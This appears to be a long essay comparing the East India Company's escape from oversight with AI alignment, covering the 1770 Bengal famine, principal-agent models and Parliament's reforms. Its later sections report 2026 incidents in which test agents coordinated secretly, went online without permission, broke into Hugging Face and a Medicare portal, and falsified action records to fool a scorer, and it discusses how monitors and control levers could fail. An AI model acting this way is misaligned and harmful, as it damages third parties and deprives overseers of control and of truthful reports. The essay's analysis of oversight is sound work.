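In 1796–97 the Company spent 81 per cent of the revenue from its three main territories on its military. In the years around 1790, the ruler of Awadh spent 74 per cent of his revenue on paying the Company to defend him, so Awadh's taxes were helping to fund the Company's army.

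The Company's Maratha rivals also spent about 80 per cent of their revenue on war, so heavy military spending cannot explain why the Company won. Roy argues that war affected the two sides' tax bases differently. Indian rulers commonly paid their commanders by giving them the right to tax a piece of land, so each campaign could leave the treasury with less revenue. The revenue of the Peshwa, the head of the Maratha states, fell from £4 million in 1765 to £2.1 million in 1813. The Company kept the taxes in its own hands and paid more of its men as regular soldiers. It was also lucky in its geography, since Bengal yielded about £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, compared with £14 in Mysore in 1799.

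Steady taxes also made it easier for the Company to borrow. Its debt rose from 120 per cent of yearly revenue in 1793 to over 300 per cent in 1809, and the Company raised nine-tenths of its war finance in India. Indian commercial groups supplied its campaigns with goods and money, according to a review in Open of a later book by Roy. Most of its soldiers were also Indian, led by a small number of European officers. Popular accounts put this army at 200,000 or 260,000 men, but the lower figure, Dalrymple's, is for a date nearly half a century after Plassey, so it doesn't show how many men fought there. Roy thinks the Europeans probably did not have the larger army in the battles that mattered most.

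Nearly all these figures come from after 1772, when the loop was well established. Roy finds no dramatic rise in revenue in the first years after 1765, and the famine wiped out some of the early gains. *Constructing a colonial state* (Roy 2026) credits the settlement of 1793, a reform of land rights, with strengthening the revenue that paid for a centrally controlled army. For the period up to 1772, it is safer to say that troops had secured the revenue and that it was paying for them than to say that either was growing quickly because of the other.

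### Taxes in a famine

Bengal's harvest was poor in 1768 and failed in 1769. That September Muhammad Reza Khan, the Indian official who managed much of the government, warned the Company's council in Calcutta about the drought, and John Cartier, the council's second-ranking member, wrote to the directors. In October the council bought several thousand tonnes of rice for its army.

In December Reza Khan and another Indian official, Shitab Rai, proposed taxing each peasant according to his harvest. The council did not reply. In January Cartier suggested cutting the land tax by about 7 per cent in the affected areas, but changed his mind ten days later because people were still paying. When the spring harvest was also poor, the council followed Reza Khan's advice and raised taxes by 10 per cent to meet its revenue targets. By mid-May people were starving on a huge scale.

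The council did open rice kitchens. In Murshidabad, the nawab's capital, it paid a little under half their cost. The nawab paid the rest, along with Reza Khan and other wealthy Indians, including the Jagat Seths. Similar kitchens in Calcutta and Burdwan fed about 3,000 people a day, very few for a famine of this size. Meanwhile, some of the Company's employees were cornering grain for their own profit.

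Cartier's change of mind is perhaps the most revealing decision. The council watched revenue most closely, and revenue held up for months after the distress was plain. An encyclopaedia article, *Great Bengal famine of 1770*, reports that land revenue fell by only 14 per cent during the famine year. Citing the historian McLane, it adds that the Company collected more in 1771 than in 1768, and that Warren Hastings, later governor-general, acknowledged "violent" tax collecting. The council taxed a starving province without orders from London to do so, because it had soldiers to pay and targets to meet, and the peasants had no means of refusing.

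Estimates of deaths in the Bengal famine of 1770 range from about one million to ten million. The high figure goes back to that year, when the Company's directors reckoned that a third of the population had died, and the Environment & Society Portal still gives "as many as ten million". The historian Rajat Datta calls such numbers inflated and puts the toll at about 1.2 million. The demographer Tim Dyson finds ten million "barely credible" and says that, on Datta's evidence, even five million may be too many. The lower figures look better supported, but they are still guesses, because there was no census, many Company officials seldom left Calcutta, and some of the people missing from deserted villages had moved elsewhere.

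### The rescue of 1772

The Company collected taxes in Bengal but owed much of its debt in London. To bring the revenue home, it bought Indian goods and sold them in Britain, which took time, and the proceeds depended on the sale price. The famine had killed many of the spinners and weavers who made those goods. The army was expensive, shareholders wanted higher dividends from their new province, and since 1767 the Company had owed the British government £400,000 a year as a share of the gains.

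In the summer of 1772 credit dried up in London during a banking crisis, and the Company's directors could not pay its bills as they fell due. They turned to the Bank of England and then asked the government for a loan, which gave Parliament the opportunity to regulate the Company from 1773. Although the Company could tax Bengal without asking ministers, it needed their help to survive the crisis. Ministers could not easily abandon it either, because they had come to count on the £400,000 and because the Company's stock was, in Dalrymple's words, "a pillar of British public finance".

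### Did it drift into government, or start there?

Most people who looked back on this found it bizarre. Adam Smith called the Company a "strange absurdity". In 1833 Thomas Babington Macaulay, who worked for it, thought it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders should govern more people than the British government did. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution of Hastings, said the Company's constitution "began in commerce and ended in empire". In this older version of the story, merchants built forts to protect their warehouses, hired soldiers to protect the forts, and took over taxes to pay the soldiers, without ever deciding to rule India.

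In his book, Philip Stern argues that the Company was already a governing body long before Plassey, when cities, guilds and universities also exercised authority over people and "the state" had no monopoly of government. He compares its governors and councils to lords of a manor, who could administer justice, levy fines and control the people living within their bounds. The Company's seventeenth-century courts, coins and wars fit this pattern. Peers, who reviewed the book, finds the case compelling and concludes that Plassey was not the break people often think it was.

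Older histories already contained some of the evidence. Ilbert called 1600 to 1765 "the trading period", but he also wrote that the Company's change from trading association to territorial sovereign was "very apparent" in the charters of the 1660s. *British Dominion in India*, a history Ilbert drew on, dates the Company's "assumption" of independent jurisdiction to 1687.

Stern is convincing about what sort of body the Company was, but that does not explain how it came to rule so many people. A council that regulated umbrellas in Madras was a government, but nobody in 1687 could have predicted from it that the Company would one day tax 30 million people. That took the break-up of the Mughal empire, a war with France and a nawab whose own commanders and bankers wanted him gone. Roy, looking at the same growth from the Indian side, calls the Company's state "a fundamental rupture" in how rulers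 governed. Both historians can be right, because the Company's men may have been doing what they had long done, but on a scale and with a tax system that no Indian state could match.

According to the older account, the Company's growth was unplanned, which fits what is known of its founders, who wanted pepper and cloth. Parliament had created a rival to the Company in 1698 and could still set terms for its rescue after 1772, so unplanned growth does not show that the Company escaped Parliament's control.

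If Stern is right, even "drift" is too strong a word for much of the story. The Crown had given the Company courts, soldiers, a mint and the right to make war, usually because the Company asked for them and had money to lend, and the Company's officers used them. On this view, someone comparing the Company with an AI system would do better to study the permissions its makers granted than to look for a moment of rebellion. The distance between London and Calcutta still matters, because the Company had general permission to make war, but no one in London ordered it to replace the nawab, although the directors kept the proceeds.

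The case that the Company escaped its overseer's control is stronger if the overseer is the Mughal emperor. The Company collected Bengal's taxes as his *diwan*, or revenue officer, and in principle he could have appointed another. But he had granted the Company that office after losing a battle to its army, and he had no army that could take the office back.

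## Why could company directors not control their own servants, and do AI developers face the same problem?

Unlike the Mughal emperor, the directors in London could dismiss the men who governed Bengal. They could end the career of a Company employee, or "servant", with one letter. But the letter took months to arrive, and it replied to accounts that had taken months to reach London, so the directors were often judging events from the previous year.

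They also depended on the servant's version of events. If a cargo of cloth sold badly, the market might have been poor, or the servant might have kept the best pieces to sell for himself. Economists call this hidden action, because the principal sees the result but not the conduct that led to it. Hidden action was easy in Asia, where many servants ran a private trade alongside the Company's. *Employee Opportunism in Two Early Modern British Trading Companies*, a thesis on the East India Company and the Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in subarctic Canada, finds that distance left both companies' overseas business almost entirely to their employees' discretion.

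### When honesty pays

Suppose a servant has a chance to cheat. Let g be what he gains by it, p the chance that the directors find out, and L what he loses if they do, including anything he has to pay back. Cheating brings him g and costs him p × L on average. If he cares only about money and doesn't mind risk, he stays honest when

p × L ≥ g

In an example with invented figures, a clerk can pocket £200. His post pays £50 a year more than he could earn elsewhere, and he expects to keep it for ten years, so dismissal would cost him £500, ignoring interest. In London, where a supervisor can walk over to his desk, the chance of discovery is one in two. His expected loss is £250, so he leaves the money alone. In Bengal, the chance is one in ten and the expected loss is £50, so he takes the money.

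To keep him honest in Bengal, the directors must raise L to at least g/p, which is £2,000. They could demand a £500 bond, which he forfeits if they catch him, but that raises his expected loss only to £100. They could pay him £200 a year more than he could earn elsewhere, but they would have to pay every other servant the same, including those who steal. Or they could let him trade for himself while he stays in the service. If this trade is worth another £200 a year to him, dismissal costs him £2,500, and the directors pay him nothing extra.

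| Situation | p | L | p × L | g | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, salary only | 0.5 | £500 | £250 | £200 | yes |
| Bengal, salary only | 0.1 | £500 | £50 | £200 | no |
| Bengal, salary and bond | 0.1 | £1,000 | £100 | £200 | no |
| Bengal, salary and private trade | 0.1 | £2,500 | £250 | £200 | yes |
| The same, but dismissal takes two years | 0.1 | £2,000 | £200 | £200 | only just |
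| The same, but he is going home in two years | 0.1 | £0 | £0 | £200 | no |

The last two rows show how slow letters reduce L. If it takes two years for the evidence to reach the directors and the dismissal to come back, a servant who would otherwise have lost ten years in his post loses only eight. A servant who plans to go home in two years loses nothing, because he would leave before the dismissal arrived.

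Private trade can also make the problem worse. A servant who trades legally can hide illegal deals among the legal ones, which lowers p, and use the Company's money and warehouses for his own business, which raises g. We cannot determine from invented numbers which effect was larger.

### What the companies tried

In the English company, private trade seems to have helped discipline more than it harmed it. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, treats each servant as having two jobs, one for the Company and one for himself. She found that private trade and the threat of dismissal made the contracts work, even though servants used the Company's resources for their own business, and that salaries and bonds served little purpose.

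*Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (Carlos and Nicholas, 1990) argues that the Hudson's Bay Company understood the problem of controlling its overseas managers and dealt with it through employment contracts, control systems and a social structure that suited its aims. Historians had previously argued that communication was too slow for any chartered company to control such managers. *Managing the Manager* (Carlos and Nicholas, 1993) runs simulations using a principal-agent model calibrated with the company's records. It concludes that dishonest managers were a potential problem but that the company had them under control.

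A model of this kind estimates what self-interested managers would do under the company's terms, but it cannot count frauds that nobody noticed. The Hudson's Bay Company may also have found its managers easier to control, since a manager who stole furs on a remote coast had few people to sell them to, whereas a servant in Bengal lived among merchants and bankers. Understanding the problem was not always enough to solve it. The stockholders and managers of the Royal African Company, which held the English monopoly of trade with West Africa, were well aware of the difficulties that eventually overwhelmed it.

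The Dutch East India Company lost much of its control over its servants. In a 1996 article, the sociologist Julia Adams described the Dutch and English companies as chains of patronage, in which servants depended on the favour of powerful people at home. This dependence disciplined Dutch servants as long as they had no other route to a fortune. As the English company grew, Dutch servants could secretly make money through it, and their directors' control decayed. The English company's growth raised g in the formula, and it lowered L because a servant with English business partners had less to fear from dismissal. Adams compared only two organisations, so it is hard to separate the effect of English competition from the Dutch company's other problems.

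The Dutch directors were also flawed principals. *The Dutch in Java*, an older history, describes them as secretive, corrupt and free from outside control, and describes their government in Asia as independent of them in most matters.

The largest set of evidence concerns lower-ranking servants of the same company. *Agents with Principles* (Wezel and Ruef, 2017) uses the personnel records of more than half a million seafarers from 1700 to 1796 to study desertion. While the company treated private trade as subordinate to its chain of command, monitoring reduced desertion. When it put private trade above the chain of command, social bonds worked better. Desertion is much easier to count than fraud because a sailor's absence is hard to hide, but a study of absences provides little evidence about servants who stayed at their posts and stole.

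The sociologist Emily Erikson doubted that tighter control would have helped the English company. In her 2014 book *Between Monopoly and Free Trade*, she argued that the Company succeeded partly because it tolerated private trade. Captains seeking their own profits tried new ports and passed on what they learned, so the Company came to trade across a wider network of markets than its directors could have planned from London. If she is right, some of what the formula counts as cheating gave the Company free information about markets. But this is success only from the Company's point of view. The same freedom allowed servants to replace the ruler of Bengal and corner grain in a famine, and the formula leaves out everyone who was neither a director nor a servant.

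### Can economists reassure us about AI?

In the AI version of this problem, AI agents take the place of the Company's servants, and the developer takes the place of its directors. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) started from the fact that contracts leave things out. A contract for peas, for example, may not cover payment if the peas are rotten. They thought that economists' work on such gaps could help AI researchers, whose instructions to a system are incomplete in the same way. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents that delegate to one another. It also argues that economists had already defined "deferred subversion" and some of the other newer terms for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals.

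Economics can also be used to argue against fears of AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems become good at meeting whatever targets people set, some of them seek influence along the way, and people eventually cannot recover control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that this scenario did not fit the large literature on agency failures. Economists measure such failures partly by agency rents, which are what a delegate gets beyond the minimum needed to hire him. Hanson took Christiano to be predicting that more capable delegates would extract rents large enough to ruin their principals.

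Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, answered in *And the AI would have got away with it too* that delegates betray their principals as far as they can get away with it. He said Hanson's argument depended on institutions or rivals being able to stop powerful AI systems from abusing their position. If they could not, p × L might be close to zero.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched the literature and consulted Hanson, Christiano and several economists. They concluded that it provides little evidence about AI risk either way. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually large agency rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents, as human agents do, and use them to gain influence. The main loss would come later and outside the job. If an employee buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer, the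 harm to him is enormous but is not an agency rent.

The literature is even less informative about sudden accidents, in which a system does something its makers never thought of. Carlier and Davidson borrow Stuart Russell's example of a machine that is told to reverse ocean acidification and does so by using up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the delegate, so they exclude this sort of accident and cannot show that it is unlikely.

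Carlier and Davidson also searched extensively but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the delegate. Economists usually study the opposite situation, such as a large firm taking advantage of a customer. Even a small change in the models' assumptions can change their conclusions.

Hanson replied to Carlier and Davidson that he had not called the literature strong evidence, only said that anyone who thinks AI differs radically from ordinary delegation should have to argue for it. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their employees might do, and that economists could model this if it mattered. Carlier and Davidson answered that the economists they had consulted did not expect to learn much from such models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. If a modeller assumes that the delegate has a ruinous option the principal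 doesn't know about, the principal in the model will be ruined. Hanson's demand is reasonable for AI systems about as capable as an employee, but two papers provide only a weak baseline for systems much more capable than the people in charge of them.

Another reader, Wei Dai, asked why poor monitoring should produce rents if delegates compete for the work and bid down their pay. Carlier and Davidson had claimed that AI systems would inevitably extract some rents, but then said only that they could. They had already suggested that competition might be fiercer among AI systems than among people, because AI systems are easy to copy.

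They also thought that people who could not enforce their terms on AI systems would promptly notice and stop using the systems. One reader called this plausible but debatable. In 2026 OpenAI had an opportunity to notice that it could not enforce its terms on an AI system.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the tests in closed environments, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

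OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the first signs to two months earlier. On 8 May an agent in training could not finish a spreadsheet task without internet access, and it tried to get online through a store of software packages that many agents shared. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking the others for a file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store, and around that time an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and going online without permission.

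On 27 June a security alarm led OpenAI's responders to a test in which agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity disabled the store. OpenAI took it offline, found that agents had gained administrator access, and made repairs. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

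Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, 73 days after the first sign and nine days after the break-in began.

Waiting 73 days for news from Calcutta would have been quick by the standards of the Company's directors, but they could not speed up the ships, whereas OpenAI's evidence was on its own computers all along. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July, although other staff had seen messages there in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI did stop all training and use of the research model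 by 25 July, and it paused other work later, so Carlier and Davidson were right that people would stop, but too optimistic that they would do so "promptly".

### Seven hundred colleagues

OpenAI also commissioned an outside inquiry from Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what the agents were doing on the message board.

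OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents on the board impossible tasks. One of them became a sort of manager and, while it was active, handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. Other agents split their assignments and passed parts on. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid spoiling each other's work, but they still conflicted sometimes. The copies cooperated against the test, although Carlier and Davidson had suggested that copies might compete.

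Accounts of the agents' motive differ. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to their test, and OpenAI's August report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a genuine answer. On either account, the agents wanted to pass the test and had no particular wish to damage Hugging Face.

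The explanation given by Wijk and colleagues fits the messages better, but they had only six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the warnings in May and OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say any removal important to their conclusions is noted in it. One reader of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that the US transport safety board has after a plane crash.

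According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, so they had not simply misunderstood an incomplete contract. They joined because they thought it would help the others' attempts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, over 90 per cent took part. One agent described the plan as malicious and refused to join.

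### What does an AI agent have to lose?

An AI agent earns no salary and cannot look for another job. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace wages, since a system needs it to run. In the July tests, the closest equivalents to g and L were getting a pass mark and losing one, respectively.

An agent with an impossible task will fail if it is honest, so it has no pass mark to lose. L is therefore zero, and the condition for honesty is not met even if the agent is certain to be caught. It is in the same position as the servant about to sail home. Some agents on the board acted as recruiters. They sought out agents in roughly this position, with little of their budget left, and pressed them to try experiments that would probably wreck those agents' own tasks. When one agent had already spoiled its chances, a recruiter told it there was "NO scoring value loss" in going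 ahead.

The formula does not explain why those agents agreed. An agent that wrecked its own task gained nothing, and any benefit went to the other agents. Wezel and Ruef found that social bonds kept Dutch sailors at their posts, whereas the agents' readiness to help each other drew them away from their work. A developer who sets p and L for each agent separately may therefore be unpleasantly surprised by how the agents behave when they can talk to each other.

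The agents did try to lower p. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions to check how they had reached the answer. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with these records, and that about 7 per cent of the records they assessed contained small, successful falsifications. In the cases they saw, whenever agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the scorer, not people. The agents were thinking about the chance of losing marks, and seem hardly to have considered the chance that someone at OpenAI would notice a crime.

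Developers should be able to raise p far above what the Company's directors could achieve. The directors had no access to their servants' thoughts, but current models write out much of their reasoning as they work, and the July agents discussed their plans quite openly in it. OpenAI says that the automatic reviewer in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but it was not running in the tests. Better monitoring of this kind would help only as long as models keep writing down what they intend.

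Running many copies of an agent raises both the chance that one escapes and the chance that one sets off an alarm. Suppose that each of 700 agents independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way out of a closed environment. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9 per cent, and it can then tell the others how. If each agent also has a 1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is the same. Copies of the same model share habits and blind spots, so their chances are not independent. Still, the example shows how much depends on the response to the first alarm, and on 27 June OpenAI let the test continue.

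A developer can also retrain a model and so change every future copy of it, whereas dismissing a servant could at best frighten the others. Retraining is more like choosing a servant's character than threatening him. But training strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score, so a model that cheats undetected during training may become more likely to cheat. The Company's directors had made a similar mistake when they rewarded John Surman for an embassy whose cost had alarmed them. According to OpenAI, the research model had been in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. This may help explain why its agents rebuilt both so quickly.

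Instructions and surrounding software also seem to matter. After the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. Company directors never achieved a comparable result by writing to their servants. However, the figure is OpenAI's own measurement, and a hundredfold fall from 700 agents would still leave seven. This estimate is crude because many of the 700 joined only after others had started.

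### Who paid for it

Principal-agent models mainly measure losses to the principal, but in July much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had not hired the agents and had no authority over them. The agents ran their own code on its servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other companies. OpenAI's research systems were harmed too, but OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

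An OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government system in June while working on a question about medical spending. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent turned to hacking after the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked its requests for certain information. As far as anyone has reported, it worked alone. It obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

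This case took longer to come to light than the one at Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents released to the Australian parliament in late November. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the break-in until nine days after the email.

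For the first 54 days of this delay, OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the incident. For the next 29 days, the company knew about it but the Australian government did not. Ministers were in a position somewhat like that of the directors in London, who had to wait for letters from the people whose conduct they needed to judge. The prime minister, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), said that the investigation would look into why the government's own systems had not detected anything.

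The Australian government cannot fine an agent, so it plans to raise L for the company behind it. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, they include a regulator that can impose significant penalties, mandatory incident reporting within a set time, and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the June break-in, which violated no existing law.

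The Czech magazine Computertrends reports in *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* that AI companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, although OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report them. Raising only the penalty could backfire, because a company that reports its own agent raises its own p. The Australian plan therefore partly protects companies from penalties if they report on time.

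## How were the companies brought back under control?

British ministers in the 1760s, like Australian ministers in 2026, knew little about what a distant company's agents were doing. In *The policy-makers*, Bowen (2009) judges most politicians of the time ill-equipped to deal with India, which Parliament had rarely discussed before.

In 1767 ministers argued over whether the East India Company or the Crown had the better claim to the Company's new territory in Bengal. William Pitt the Elder, who led the government, was in bed with gout. Charles Townshend and others favoured the Company, and the government and the Company settled the matter in private talks. Townshend later owned Company stock, as *The East India Company and Parliament’s “Fateful Decision” of 1767* (2019) points out. The Company kept Bengal in return for a yearly payment that ministers came to rely on.

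### What Parliament changed, and what it left alone

The East India Company's cash crisis put ministers in a stronger position. In 1773 they lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act. Most of the steps that followed still left the Company with something valuable. *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012) dates the end of the process to 1 June 1874, when the Company ceased to exist.

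| Year | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | A governor-general and council in Calcutta, and a royal court there | The Company's territory, army and monopoly |
| 1784 | A board of ministers supervised the directors | The monopoly, and the right to appoint officials |
| 1793 | The Company had to carry 3,000 tons of British exports a year for other firms | The rest of the monopoly, for twenty years |
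| 1813 | Other British merchants could trade with India | The monopoly of trade with China, and the government of India |
| 1833 | The Company stopped trading | The government of India, and the dividends |
| 1853 | The Crown chose some of the directors, and the Company's rule no longer had a fixed term | The Company's army and administration |
| 1858 | The Crown took over the territory and army | Most of the officials, and the dividends |
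| 1874 | The Company dissolved | British rule |

The Regulating Act gave the governor-general a casting vote on his council but no veto, so the other members could outvote him. Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, eventually fought a duel with his main opponent on the council, Philip Francis.

The Act also changed how shareholders elected the 24 directors. Six now retired each year and had to wait a year before standing again. Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, reports that the directors in office published a list of six recommended candidates, normally the six whose year out was ending, and the shareholders elected them. Challengers tried to defeat the list only three times between 1784 and 1834 and failed each time. So despite the required turnover, the Company had about thirty directors who served more or less for life.

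Pitt's India Act of 1784, named after William Pitt the Younger, who was by then prime minister, created the Board of Control. Shareholders had previously been able to reverse the directors' decisions, but they could no longer veto a proposal that the Board had approved. Henry Dundas, who later became the Board's president, also used the government's influence over shareholders to get his candidates elected as directors, and reportedly kept a waiting list.

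Ministers could now direct policy in India, but they did not use this authority to keep the Company small. Philips observes that over the next fifty years the Company gradually lost its trading privileges while becoming the paramount power in India.

### The trial of Warren Hastings

Parliament also tried to hold an individual responsible by impeaching Warren Hastings, who had left office in 1785, for corruption and misrule. In an impeachment, the House of Commons prosecutes and the House of Lords judges. The trial opened on 13 February 1788, and the Lords acquitted him in 1795.

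Burke's case against Hastings grew partly out of a private feud. According to a passage from William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* quoted in Isegoria's *Cornwallis’s mission was now to make sure that the same never happened* (2023), Francis came home after his duel with Hastings, bought a seat in Parliament with his Indian fortune and lobbied against him. In 1782 he won over Edmund Burke, who had never been to India and whose family had lost money speculating in Company stock. Dalrymple considers Hastings largely innocent and thinks Burke prosecuted the wrong man, though he does not defend the Company's general conduct in Bengal.

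DT Next quotes Edward Thurlow, who presided over Warren Hastings's trial, as saying that corporations "have neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". That is a good reason to prosecute officers instead, but no director stood trial with Hastings, although the directors had kept the proceeds.

A seven-year trial is a punishment even for a defendant who is acquitted, and later governors may have behaved better for fear of one. However, if officials can be punished this way without being convicted, they have as much reason to avoid making enemies as to govern well.

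### Why the Company was hard to discipline

When the East India Company's charter came up for renewal in 1781, the prime minister, Lord North, had a war in America to pay for. According to *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2017), North first asked the Company to lend the government £2 million, then £1.4 million. When it refused, he threatened to end its charter. He settled for a single payment of £400,000, which the Company did not pay in full, and three-quarters of any dividends above 8 per cent. North could not risk carrying out his threat because France also wanted the revenues of India, and the Company was paying for the army that kept the French out.

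Two years later Charles James Fox proposed a bill to bring the Company under tighter government control. The directors and shareholders allied with King George III to defeat the bill in the House of Lords. The defeat helped bring down the government.

According to DT Next, the Company was caught in 1693 using its shares to buy influence with ministers and members of Parliament, and it later turned to backing sympathetic candidates.

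The number of MPs who had a stake in the Company is uncertain. DT Next says around 40 per cent owned stock, but gives no year. Open's *The First Predator* says nearly a quarter, but only for the MPs who voted that the tax grant of 1765 belonged to the Company and not the Crown. Philips instead used parliamentary lists and Company records to count the MPs who represented the Company's interests. Bogart's summary gives 57 in 1784, about a tenth of the House of Commons, rising to 101 in 1805 and falling to 62 in 1818.

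These figures can all be right, since an MP could own shares without taking the Company's side. Philips's figures are the best guide to the Company's strength in the Commons, because they have dates and a known method. The 40 per cent figure is somewhat doubtful, because the same essay says that about one MP in twenty sat on the Company's board. That would have been about 28 men when the Commons had 558 members, but the board had only 24 seats.

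The Company's MPs did not vote as a bloc. In 1790 about half of them supported the government and over a third supported the opposition. Bogart thinks the Company still had considerable power, because the 35 MPs on the government's side could have made it much harder for Pitt to govern by withdrawing their support.

### How it lost its trade and then its territory

In 1813 manufacturers in Manchester and merchants in Liverpool wanted to trade with India themselves, and supporters of open trade sent Parliament 130 petitions. The Treasury also had less revenue to lose by opening the trade. Apart from tea, the Company's goods came mostly from India, and duties on them had fallen from 2.9 per cent of government revenue in 1799 to 0.2 per cent in 1810.

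Chance played a part too. In April 1812, 57 per cent of the Company's MPs were on the government's side. In May an assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, and after the autumn election the figure fell to 28 per cent. One director admitted he'd had "no idea we stood on such weak ground". The Company kept its monopoly of the China trade for another twenty years, partly because duties on tea were bringing in more revenue than ever.

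After 1833 the Company's only business was governing. Robins describes it at this stage as the "profit-making agent of the British Crown". In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year the Crown took over. The shareholders lost little, because the Act of 1858 charged their dividends to the revenues of India, and Indian taxpayers went on paying them until the Company dissolved.

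### Can states master corporations?

According to Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*, Dalrymple thinks this history proves that "states can master corporations", even those with private armies. He also thinks governments today have the means to do so but lack the nerve. Dublin Review of Books' *A Licence to Print Money* describes an older version of this view, in which Parliament, acting on the will of England, eventually curbed the Company's abuses.

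The Crown took over the Company 85 years after the Regulating Act. But if control means the power to give orders, ministers had it from 1784. In that case, they share the blame for what the Company did afterwards. It conquered Mysore in 1799 and promoted the opium trade to China, which the Chinese government had banned. The Spectator observes that even under parliamentary oversight, the Company served its shareholders rather than the millions of people it governed.

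Much of the harm the Company did also came before Parliament intervened, and it helped make that intervention possible. The Bengal famine began three years before the first Act and helped cause the cash crisis that gave ministers their chance to take control.

These Acts moved control from the Company's directors to ministers and then to the Crown. A Bengali peasant who had paid taxes to the Company in 1857 paid them to the Queen's officials in 1859, and none of the Acts gave Indians a vote on who should govern them.

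The Company had not really escaped from Parliament, which could always have stopped it, although in 1781 North was unwilling to accept the consequences of doing so. But it had escaped from the Mughal emperor by 1765, and nothing Parliament did restored his authority. The Company's history therefore shows that a strong home state can control its corporations, but not that other states can.

### Which levers would work on an AI system?

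Because charters expired, Parliament could decline to renew the Company's without proving that it had done wrong. The Stuart kings had licensed rival traders in the middle of the Company's term, and in 1641 Charles I took £63,283 worth of its pepper on credit, about half of which he and his successors never paid for. After 1744, governments reopened the monopoly only when the charter ran out. A developer can similarly give an AI agent access to a network or a tool for a fixed period, so that the access ends unless someone renews it. As with the charters, people find it hard to refuse renewal once they depend on the agent's work.

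The Company's need for a loan gave Parliament the chance to intervene in 1773, but the Company had repaid the money by 1777. An AI system depends on its developer for computers and electricity all the time, not only in a crisis, so the developer has much stronger leverage than Parliament had. That leverage would weaken if the system could earn money or copy itself to machines that its developer did not control.

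Britain also had greater force than the Company in London, where the directors and their property were, because the Company's army was in India. A developer has a comparable advantage as long as the system runs on the developer's own machines.

Personal liability has no obvious counterpart for AI systems. An AI system has no body to imprison, and nobody has shown that the threat of a trial would deter one. Courts can punish its developers, but that puts pressure on them rather than on the system.

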